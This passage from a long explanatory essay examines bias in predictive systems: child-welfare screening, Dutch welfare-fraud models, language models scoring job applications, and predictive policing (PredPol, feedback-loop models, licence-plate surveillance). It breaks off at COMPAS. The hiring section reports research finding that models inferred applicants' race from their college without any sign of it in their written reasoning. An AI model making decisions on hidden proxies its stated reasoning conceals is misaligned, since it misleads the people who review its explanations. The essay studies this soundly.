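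The county also reports that the tool made treatment more equal. Among the highest-risk reports, the gap between investigation rates for black and white children fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. The gap in removal rates after an investigation fell from 4.3 points to 1.2. Two of the tool's designers co-wrote the study behind these figures, but a separate evaluation found changes in the same direction. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, also found that the racial gap in investigations halved.

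This is good evidence that screeners became more consistent, but it doesn't address the objection about poverty and only partly addresses the one about race. The 10.6 and 1.8 figures compare black and white children with similar scores, while the ACLU's 33% and 20% show how often each group gets a high score. Staff could treat every score identically and still investigate black families more often because the data led to high scores for them more often. The ACLU cites research in which screeners' overrides made the racial gap smaller than it would have been if they had always followed the tool. Some screeners overrode it because they thought a score mainly reflected a family's poverty.

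The ACLU asked the county for comment twice before publishing and received none. A county spokesman later declined to answer detailed questions about the criticisms, according to Youth Today. The county still uses the tool.

### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model originally built by the consulting firm Accenture to rank them by their risk of breaking the rules, and the city investigated roughly the top thousand each year. Investigators could ask for bank statements or visit people's homes, where some reportedly counted the toothbrushes. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism non-profit, obtained the model and, because of a mistake by the city, its training data.

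The model had no input for ethnicity, but about 20 of its 315 inputs concerned language. To isolate their effect, the journalists ran two copies of the data through the model, one in which everyone spoke Dutch badly and one in which everyone spoke it well. People were 2.22 times as likely to get a high-risk score in the copy where they spoke Dutch badly.

The journalists published the work with the magazine WIRED. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) follows an invented claimant through the ranking. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked at 16,815, and anyone above 27,000 risked an investigation. Making the claimant a woman added 4,542 places. Two children added 2,134, a recent separation from a long-term partner 3,267, and trouble paying bills 1,959. Together, these changes moved the claimant to 28,717, above the threshold. Trouble paying bills therefore raised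 a claimant's risk of investigation, even though it is a common reason people need welfare.

Another 54 inputs came from caseworkers' subjective assessments. In one field the software recorded only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so a note that someone showed a desire to achieve results had the same effect as a note that they showed none. Age had the strongest influence of any input, and young people scored highest. But the 12,707 training cases included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample.

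Language is a difficult case because it may be relevant in itself. The label covered both honest mistakes and deliberate fraud, and claimants had to report small changes in their circumstances through a process that many did not understand. Someone who reads Dutch badly is probably more likely to miss a deadline. If so, language was partly a proxy for ethnicity and partly a real predictor of mistakes, and the city might have prevented more mistakes by translating its letters than by investigating claimants. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has said that selecting people as high-risk because of their language is indirect discrimination on grounds of origin.

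The journalists could not tell whether people with high scores broke the rules more often, because Rotterdam refused to release outcomes by group. The model performed poorly overall. The city's evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. A random check found a violation in about 21% of cases, so about 32% of the people the model flagged would have had one.

Rotterdam changed the list of inputs four times to try to remove bias, then suspended the system in 2021 after a critical external review. It later accepted that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

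### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Officials began designing it in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over childcare benefits. The tax authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, many of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021. In Amsterdam, a caseworker read each new welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of those cases. The city wanted the model to flag fewer people for investigation, choose them more accurately and treat groups fairly. The city also expected to save €2.4 million a year.

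Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project using interviews and city documents. The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff can see what raised a score. Its 15 inputs included previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also left out postcodes because these could reveal ethnicity.

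They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. These are the results for the original model by nationality:

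| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Dutch applicants fared worse by the last measure. The city chose the second measure as its test of fairness to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, people without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

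Deleting the sensitive attributes and the most obvious proxy had therefore failed. Nobody has published which of the 15 inputs accounted for the difference, and prejudiced labels could have contributed. But when the city tested the caseworkers in the same way, it found the opposite pattern. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so the model had not simply copied them.

The developers tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each case counts. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data have the label. If each labelled Western case counts as 1.25 cases and each unlabelled one as 0.83, the Western group counts as about 50 labelled and 50 unlabelled cases. Swapping the two weights does the same for the non-Western group. Treating traits that reveal nationality as signs of a bad application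 then does less to improve the model's fit to the training data.

In testing, this reweighting removed almost all of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants. The developers could do this only because the city had kept records of nationality, which it had withheld from the model. They did not try to correct for other characteristics, and Lighthouse found that the reweighting had increased the gap between full-time parents and other applicants.

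Some people doubted that better testing would be enough. The Participation Council, an advisory group that includes people on welfare, persuaded the city to drop some inputs. In March 2022, however, it called for an end to the project, writing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who advised the city, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain areas.

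In mid-2023 the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others.

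Lighthouse thinks the model flagged too many applicants because its developers, whose training data contained far too many suspicious cases, set the threshold too low. The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting raised the scores of people who resembled Western applicants, so it may have overcorrected for nationality, but nobody had reweighted the data by sex. Chance may have played a part. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a gap of 22% or more in either direction would arise in about one pilot in 13 even if the model treated the sexes alike. The city had promised fairness, and the pilot was too small to rule out a new bias against women, though it may also have been too small to prove one.

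Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another year to improve the model but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say it wasn't discriminating. Rutger Groot Wassink, who ran social affairs for the city, told the council in late November 2023 that the pilot would stop. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry now lists Smart Check as out of use.

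Stopping the pilot did not make the process fair, because the work went back to caseworkers, whose errors the city had already measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called it "a bit like no decision". De Zwart asked why the city didn't instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A proxy for poverty would be useful in such a system, and a false positive would mean little more than an unnecessary letter.

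### Language models that read job applications

Amsterdam's developers could at least examine each of their 15 inputs, but an employer who gives CVs to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, has no such list. The model processes the whole text, including the applicant's name, college and writing style, any of which may reveal race, sex or class.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned the applicants' identities at random, so any average difference between groups had to come from how the models responded to them. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and black men got lower ones. The researchers estimated that these differences in scores could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage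 points.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found a different pattern in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate removed most of the bias. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a rule that only the top 10% of candidates should get an interview, differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring black applicants over white ones and women over men.

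Removing the names didn't solve the problem, because the models could infer race from an applicant's college. A historically black college on a CV is a proxy, much like the postcode in the invented town. There was no sign of this in the models' written reasoning, so a recruiter who read it would not have noticed. The researchers got better results by neutralising the patterns in a model's internal calculations that corresponded to race and sex, which usually reduced the differences to less than 1 point.

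Dialect can also be a proxy for race. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave earlier language models statements in African American English and standard American English, without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

Developers have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the sizes of these effects don't describe current products. The two 2025 studies tested overlapping sets of commercial models with different tasks and instructions, and one found a disadvantage for black men while the other found an advantage for black applicants. An employer therefore can't rely on a vendor's audit of the same model under another prompt, and would have to test the model with its own instructions and the kinds of CV it receives.

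## Predictive policing and feedback between patrols and data

Predictive policing includes both person-based and place-based systems. A person-based system forecasts who will commit a crime or become the victim of one. Durham's HART, for example, made forecasts about people whom officers had already arrested. A place-based system forecasts where and when crimes will happen, so that a force can send patrols there in advance. Some police forces have used place-based models that output only a list of places.

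Predictive policing can alter the records used to train it. A patrol sent to a street because of a forecast can find offences that nobody would otherwise have recorded, and those records help to produce the next forecast. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data that its developers later use to train or test it.

The strength of the loop depends on how crimes get into the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, from discovered incidents, which officers come across on patrol. Burglary victims will probably call the police wherever the patrols are, so moving a patrol car to another district shouldn't change the number of reported burglaries much, except by deterring some. Reports are still biased, since residents who distrust the police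 call them less. Police learn about cannabis possession, however, mainly by searching people, and they search people where they patrol.

### Lists of people

In 2012 Chicago's police started the Strategic Subject List, a person-based system that scored residents from 0 to 500 on their likelihood of being involved in violence, as either gunman or victim. By 2016 more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to attract police attention, according to *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a review of the evidence by the R Street Institute, a think tank. An early version of the list included Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old black man with no violent record. In late 2013 a police commander visited him to warn him against committing further crimes, as Lum and Isaac (2016) report in *To predict and serve*.

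The research institute RAND evaluated the first version and found that people on the list were no less likely to be shot, but police were more likely to arrest them. Because the police compiled the list partly from arrest data, extra arrests could help keep a person on it. The city ended the programme in 2019. Its inspector general had criticised the scores as unreliable and objected that people faced consequences for arrests that never led to a conviction.

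In 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, began using an algorithm to identify likely offenders, some of them children. It sent deputies to their homes repeatedly, often at night, and former deputies described orders to press people until they moved away or sued. In a 2024 settlement, the office paid four residents $105,000, acknowledged that it had violated constitutional rights and agreed to end the programme permanently. The R Street Institute contrasts this with focused deterrence, in which police identify people at high risk of violence and offer them support along with a warning. Most evaluations of focused deterrence found clear reductions in violence. Both approaches start from a similar prediction, so much of the harm in Pasco County came from how the office used it.

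### PredPol's aftershock formula

PredPol, the best-known place-based system, grew out of work by the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010 and became the most widely used product of its kind in the United States. Its designers borrowed a model of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. Burglaries follow a somewhat similar pattern because burglars often return to streets where they have succeeded.

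PredPol divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet, about the size of a city block. For each box it estimates a crime rate λ at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's background rate, which doesn't depend on recent events. The sum Σ has one term for each earlier crime recorded in that box, and tᵢ is the time of that crime. Mohler, Raje and colleagues explain in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing* that θ is the number of further crimes the model predicts each crime will set off, and 1/ω is the average wait before they happen. The exponential makes the effect of each crime fade with time.

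Suppose a box has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and the average wait is ten days, so ω is 0.1. A burglary today raises the predicted rate by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, to 0.03. The rate then falls to about 0.017 after ten days and 0.011 after thirty. Each day the software ranks the boxes, and the police patrol those at the top.

The formula does not use race, income or anyone's identity, and PredPol presented this omission as a protection against bias. The formula also does not account for how many officers were in the box when the crimes were recorded. It therefore treats five offences that residents reported from an unpatrolled street the same as five that officers found by searching everybody on the corner.

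### Drug records in Oakland

To find out what this omission might do, Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, had recorded. They simulated which parts of the city it would have picked for extra patrols on each day of 2011.

No complete list of drug crimes exists, so Kristian Lum and William Isaac compared Oakland's police records with an estimate of drug use. They combined a national drug-use survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the census, to estimate the number of drug users in each square on a map of the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, with more users mainly where more people lived. But neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and not white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

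The algorithm sent patrols back to the same places. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Yet according to a column by the American Mathematical Society, the survey estimates of drug use were similar for all groups and slightly higher for white people, at just over 15%.

Lum and Isaac first assumed that patrols would find no additional crimes. They then assumed that officers would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and included those crimes in the data for the next day's forecast. The gap between the predicted crime rate in the targeted squares and the rate elsewhere grew steadily.

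According to *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* in Science News, Lum was looking for bias of "the ordinary statistical kind". The forecasts may fit recorded drug crime well and still be badly wrong about actual drug crime. The moral bias arises when police use the forecasts to watch some residents twice as closely as others who break the same law at the same rate.

One objection to the study is that it counts drug users where they live, although they may buy and use drugs elsewhere. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a post by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replied that research finds most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and nightclubs, and that about 65% of the Oakland incidents involved possession rather than dealing. The baseline is therefore reasonable for possession but a weak guide to the other third of incidents, since street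 dealing may well concentrate in a few places. It is too rough to support the exact ratio of two to one, but it would have to be wildly wrong to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

Lum also pointed out that the feedback result doesn't depend on the baseline, because the extra 20% would have made even perfectly representative records less representative. That is correct, but the 20% is an assumption, and the study had no evidence of how much more crime real patrols would find.

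Another objection was that PredPol uses crime reports rather than arrests. Lum replied that the Oakland data included incidents that ended without an arrest, and that any police data will overrepresent some areas. But Lum does not address the difference between crimes that police discover and crimes that are reported to them. Most burglary records begin with a victim's call, so the feedback loop should be much weaker for burglary.

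### One officer and two areas

Ensign and colleagues modelled the feedback between patrols and crime data using one officer, two areas and an urn. Each ball in the urn represents a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, they add another ball of that colour. The mix of colours therefore represents the department's estimate of where crime happens and also determines how likely each area is to be patrolled next.

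Even if the two areas have the same crime rate, the patrols settle at a random split that depends on the starting mix and on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 20 red balls and 10 black ones, perhaps because officers used to search area A harder, A will end up with two-thirds of the patrols on average. More data won't correct this imbalance, because the officer collects data from each area in proportion to its share of the balls.

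Now suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. A has 10/21 of the crime, or 47.6%, and Ensign and colleagues treat this as its correct share of patrols. But once patrols follow the records, the difference counts twice, because A gets fewer visits and each visit is also slightly less likely to find a crime. If the department planned each round of patrols using only the records from the round before, A's share would go from 50% to 47.6%, then 45.2%, then 42.9%, and after fifty rounds it would be below 1%. In the urn, the old records stay, which slows the drift, but Ensign and colleagues prove that it still ends with every patrol in B.

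That proof applies to an endless run of patrols, and the effect can take a very long time to appear. The mathematics of such urns implies that one starting with 100 balls of each colour would need roughly 200,000 black balls before A's share fell to a third. Real systems drift faster because they discard old records. In the paper's simulation of PredPol, the software trained only on the latest 180 days of records, so older evidence about A would soon drop out.

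The researchers also ran the urn model, with some forgetting added, on Oakland's drug data. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen area that had seven. Survey-based estimates put drug crimes at 3.69 a day in the first area and 2.36 in the second, so the first should have received 61% of the patrols. When the model counted only discovered crimes, it eventually sent every patrol to the first area.

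### What reports change

Residents report crimes in both areas, whichever one the officer visits. To include this, Ensign and colleagues give discoveries a weight w_d and reports a weight w_r, which add up to 1. If d_A and d_B are the rates at which visiting officers discover crimes and r_A and r_B are the rates at which residents report them, A's long-run share of patrols is:

share = ν − √(ν² − w_r r_A / (w_d (d_B − d_A)))

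where ν = 1/2 + w_r (r_A + r_B) / (2 w_d (d_B − d_A))

Let both kinds of rate equal the crime rates of 10% and 11%. With equal weights, ν is 0.5 + 0.105/0.01 = 11, and the fraction under the root is 0.05/0.005 = 10. A's share is then 11 − √(121 − 10) = 0.464, or 46.4%. The same calculation for other weights gives:

| Weight on discoveries | Weight on reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
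| 0% | 100% | 47.6% (correct) |
| 50% | 50% | 46.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 37.6% |
| 99% | 1% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it, but at equal weights the error is barely one percentage point. Even for Oakland's two busiest areas, where the estimated rates differ more, the formula gives the busier one about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 57%. The loop becomes serious when nearly all the data come from patrols, as they do for drug possession. It is a much smaller problem for a department that forecasts burglary from victims' calls.

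Their correction is to discard some discoveries. If the officer makes 90% of visits to A, the department should drop 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in B. In 1,000 visits, the officer makes 900 to A and finds 90 crimes, and makes 100 to B and finds 11. The department keeps 9 crimes from A and about 9.9 from B, which restores the true ratio of 10 to 11. Dividing each area's discoveries by its number of visits would also restore the ratio, without discarding records. Reports don't need correcting because they don't depend on where the officer went.

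The researchers tested the correction on PredPol by filtering the data before the software received them. Over 300 simulated years, the uncorrected forecasts varied widely from one run to the next. The corrected forecasts stayed near the right proportions, though they were still quite noisy.

The correction removes only the effect of visiting one place more often than another. If officers search people more intensively in A on each visit, the records will still exaggerate A's crime, just as the invented town's records exaggerated group A's offending. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might fail where discovered and reported crimes don't reflect the true crime rates.

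It is also debatable whether patrols should match each area's share of crime. A department that wanted its one officer to come across as many crimes as possible would send the officer to B every day, since 11% is higher than 10%. That might be sensible, but the department would be wrong to conclude from its records that A had no crime.

### The Los Angeles trial

Evidence from real patrols is much scarcer than evidence from simulations. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map with twenty boxes to patrol when they had spare time. The trial randomly assigned either the algorithm or a police analyst to choose the boxes, and the officers didn't know which had chosen them. The forecasts covered burglary,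 car theft and theft from cars, so they relied mainly on crimes that victims report.

Across whole divisions, the racial mix of people arrested hardly changed. In the Southwest division, for example, black people made up 66% of arrests on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. According to the study's test, chance alone would produce differences as large as those in the three divisions about 70% of the time. The total number of arrests didn't rise significantly in any division.

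Inside the boxes it was different:

| Division | Arrests in boxes, analyst days | Arrests in boxes, algorithm days | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst days | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood (adjusted for number of days) | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm's boxes had about twice as many arrests as the analysts' boxes. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's greater accuracy, since its boxes also had two to three times as many reported crimes. Arrests per crime were about the same or lower in the algorithm's boxes.

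This is decent evidence that replacing analysts with the algorithm didn't make arrests more racially unequal in those divisions, but it doesn't show that the arrests were fair. The analysts worked in the same department with the same history, and if they were already sending patrols to the wrong places, an algorithm that did no worse would pass the test. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with.

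The trial data also left out stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The paper reports that Los Angeles police had about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, of which 1.6% were arrests. The researchers think it unlikely that the algorithm increased stops without increasing arrests. But arrests did increase inside the boxes, and stops may well have doubled along with them.

The arrest counts in the boxes are also small. In Southwest, black people accounted for 71 of 102 arrests (70%) on analyst days and 158 of 208 (76%) on algorithm days. That difference could easily be due to chance, but a trial this small could also miss a real shift of several percentage points.

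The trial also could not have detected a slow feedback loop, because the algorithm and the analysts took turns in the same divisions and the analysts could use any extra records from the algorithm's days. Victims' reports were the main input, and the urn formula predicts little feedback in that case anyway. The trial and the Oakland simulation therefore don't contradict each other. Brantingham and colleagues themselves think pessimism may be warranted for systems that forecast arrests or offences that police have discretion to pursue.

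Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and sat on its board, according to the acknowledgements in the 2018 paper by Mohler and colleagues. The trial paper includes its counts, so anyone can redo the tests, but people with a stake in the company decided what to count.

### Patrols for victims or patrols against residents

In the second paper from PredPol's founders, Mohler and colleagues applied the aftershock model to assaults, robberies, burglaries and car thefts in Indianapolis. Per head, Hispanic residents would have received two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much, even though the data included no drug arrests. These results are harder to reconcile with the company's claim that leaving out race prevents bias.

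They then built a version with a mathematical penalty for differences in patrols per head between groups. It brought the groups close to equality for robbery and car theft, but left black and Hispanic residents with 20 to 35% more patrol for assault and burglary. To measure the loss of accuracy, they divided the share of crimes that fell in the flagged boxes by the boxes' share of the city's area. A score of 10 would mean, for instance, that 1% of the city contained 10% of the crimes. The original model scored 30% to 250% higher than the penalised one, but the penalised one still scored from 6 to over 15, compared with less than 3 for human analysts in earlier work.

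Whether the city should accept the loss of accuracy depends on why the records differ. Mohler and colleagues say that the original model's extra accuracy is artificial if biased arrests produced the difference. If more people in the neighbourhoods with more recorded crime are victims, equal patrols would take police away from residents who need them. A forecast could accurately reflect flawed records in one city and an unjust distribution of danger in another. More policing can also both protect residents and subject them to unwanted searches.

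### Millions of actual predictions

Outsiders had few real forecasts to study until 2021, when journalists found millions of PredPol's predictions on an unsecured server. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports that in Haverhill, Massachusetts, the software directed patrols to neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population and twice its average low-income population.

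The full analysis covered more than 5.9 million predictions for 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. The Markup took the 5% of neighbourhoods with the most predictions in each place and compared their residents with those of the whole city or county:

| Group | Places, out of 38, where the group's share was higher in the most-targeted neighbourhoods |
|---|---|
| Black or Latino residents | 32 |
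| Black residents | 25 |
| Latino residents | 21 |
| White residents | 8 |
| Households with incomes up to $45,000 | 27 |
| Households with incomes above $200,000 | 8 |

Across all neighbourhoods, the relationships were weaker than they might appear from the table. The typical correlation between predictions and a neighbourhood's black population was 0.16, and for low-income households it was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In some places, a significant number of predictions fell on shopping-centre car parks and other commercial sites in richer, whiter districts.

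PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that the software had no data on residents' race or income, and that some areas got more predictions because their residents reported more crime. The Markup couldn't refute this because it had no measure of crime independent of the police, and a map of predictions alone can't show whether an area has more burglary or is just policed more heavily.

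MacDonald's reply doesn't work for offences that depend on officers' discretion, such as drug crimes. PredPol advised customers against forecasting these offences, but some did so anyway. Its defenders had dismissed the Oakland study, saying that the product did not predict drug crime, but in Piscataway, New Jersey, the software made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offences. Police there arrested black people for cannabis possession at twice the rate of white people.

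### How often the forecasts come true

When police send officers to the wrong street, they lose patrol time and may bother people there without reason. The R Street Institute cites a 2023 analysis of about 23,600 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, which found that they almost never matched a reported crime. In Jacksonville, Texas, The Markup counted 3,276 predictions of assault at one public housing complex over 614 days, about five a day. Police made 31 arrests there during that period, only four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said that Jacksonville had set up too many shifts and received duplicate predictions, and some assaults don't lead to arrests, but the gap between predictions and arrests is very large.

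A forecast can have a low hit rate and still be much better than chance. Suppose a burglary happens in an average box on one shift in 5,000. If the boxes a system picks have a burglary on one shift in 250, the system is wrong 99.6% of the time but still twenty times better than random choice. The high scores in Indianapolis are therefore compatible with the poor results in Plainfield. The ratio is useful to a commander choosing where to send a spare car, but the officer sent there should know that a burglary during the shift is still very unlikely.

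Patrols could in principle have prevented the crimes PredPol predicted, as its defenders can also argue, but that can't explain the results in Plainfield, where records showed officers responding to less than 2% of predictions.

Predictive policing is better judged by whether crime falls. In the Los Angeles trial, crime dropped by 7.4% at average patrol levels on days when patrols followed the algorithm's predictions and by 3.5% on days when they followed the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. RAND's randomised evaluation of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime. A 2024 systematic review screened 161 studies of place-based prediction, and only six met its highest standard of evidence. Good evidence supports sending patrols to places where crime clusters, but nobody has shown convincingly that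 software like PredPol improves much on a well-made crime map.

### American police in 2026

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors, later took over Geolitica's customers and now offers prediction as part of a larger package. By July 2026, the R Street Institute judged that predictive policing as a separate product had largely receded.

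Law enforcement is again using prediction, this time to decide which cars to stop. Automatic licence plate readers photograph passing vehicles and record the time and place. Police have long used them to find stolen cars, but Tau and Burke (2025) reported in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* that the US Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers nationwide to identify suspicious journeys. Senator Markey's office (2025) wrote in *Letter to CBP on LPRs* that the agency, or local police acting for it, then stops the flagged vehicle on a pretext.

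Alek Schott drove from Houston to the Texas town of Carrizo Springs and back the next day. A sheriff's deputy stopped him near San Antonio for drifting out of his lane, though dashcam footage showed that he hadn't. According to Reason's *Mass Surveillance Is Powering a New Era of Pretextual Traffic Stops* (2025), officers held him for over an hour, searched his truck and found nothing. Stanley (2026) reports in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns "Suspicious"* that an intelligence centre had flagged the trip, and that a jury recently ruled in Schott's favour. Lawyers on the case say the county stopped thousands of other drivers in the same way.

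Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams also analyse Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police, according to Cox (2026), in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits*. Officers in Montana told Kyle Olson that they had stopped him for an obstructed number plate, but a document from his court case showed that one of these teams had prompted the stop. Olson was carrying marijuana from the licensed California farm where he worked, and prosecutors charged him with driving under the influence and later with intent to distribute.

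Olson's case would count as a success for the system and Schott's as a failure, but nobody outside the agencies knows how many of each there are. An officer who stopped another driver, Grace Knowles, told her about people his team had caught with large sums of cash. Such stories mean little without the number of people stopped who had nothing to hide. That number is hard to find because officers use pretexts for the stops, so the paperwork records a lane change or an obstructed plate and omits the prediction that prompted the stop. If agencies log only the searches that turn something up, any model trained on those logs will lack the data needed to identify which of its patterns are worthless.

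Private companies now sell similar analysis to local police. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* that Flock Safety, a large supplier of plate readers, has advertised a tool called Multi-State Insights. Immigration officers have software called ELITE that scores how likely a person is to be at an address. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, Laperruque (2026) describes an officer who testified that a raid had begun with a lead from ELITE but did not know what evidence its recommendations were based on.

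The United States has no federal law specifically for these systems. The Fourth Amendment requires police to have specific grounds for suspicion before they detain someone, and the R Street Institute warns that treating a computer's flag as sufficient grounds would stretch that rule badly. An officer can avoid the issue by using a pretext for the stop, such as a problem with the number plate.

### Britain and the European Union

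Kent Police took part in early trials of PredPol and stopped using it in 2018, but other British forces have their own systems. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that 32 UK forces had used place-based prediction and 11 had used person-based prediction. That August, the government announced plans for a crime map of England and Wales that would forecast where offences such as knife crime are likely, with a target date of 2030. No British statute specifically bans predictive policing, so forces work under general equality, data protection and human rights law.

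Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban generally does not cover systems that forecast crime by place, like the one Dutch police introduced nationally in 2017. It might cover a program that flagged drivers only because of where they had travelled, because EU law counts automated analysis of a person's movements as profiling.

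## Comparing groups: calibration, error rates and the COMPAS risk score

When a court or police force makes a forecast about a named person, anyone with the later records can check whether it came true and count the errors separately for each group. In much of the argument about biased risk scores, someone finds that a statistic differs between black and white defendants and concludes that the system treats one group unfairly. But there are several statistics to choose from, and a system can be equal by one and very unequal by another.

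### Three kinds of equality

A system has equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity, if it flags the same share of each group. This standard reflects the moral view that groups should share a benefit or burden evenly unless they differ in a way that ought to count. American employment regulators use a loose version called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, an employer that hires 50% of male applicants risks a discrimination claim if it hires fewer than 40% of female applicants.

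*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) gives two counterexamples to the universal rule that equal selection rates are right exactly when the differences between groups come from measurement errors or social injustice. The American hospital programme for people with complex illnesses suggests another. Black patients there were sicker on average. If injustice made them sicker, equal selection rates would deny extra care to some of the people that injustice had harmed.

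Equal error rates, or equalised odds, require the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same in each group. The rationale is that people who would not reoffend should all face the same chance of being wrongly flagged, whatever their race.

A risk score is calibrated within groups if it means the same thing for everyone. For example, if 30% of white defendants with a certain score reoffend, then 30% of black defendants with that score also reoffend. An official can then treat equal scores as equal evidence without asking about race. Predictive parity is a cruder criterion that applies only to flags, or labels of high risk, and requires the same share of them to be correct in each group. A calibrated score can fail this test. A court might flag everyone with a risk of 60% or more. If most flagged people in one group have a risk of 80% and most in the other have a risk of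 60%, a larger share of the first group's flags will be correct.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a risk assessment tool that the company Northpointe sold to courts across the United States. It scores defendants from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labeled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial.

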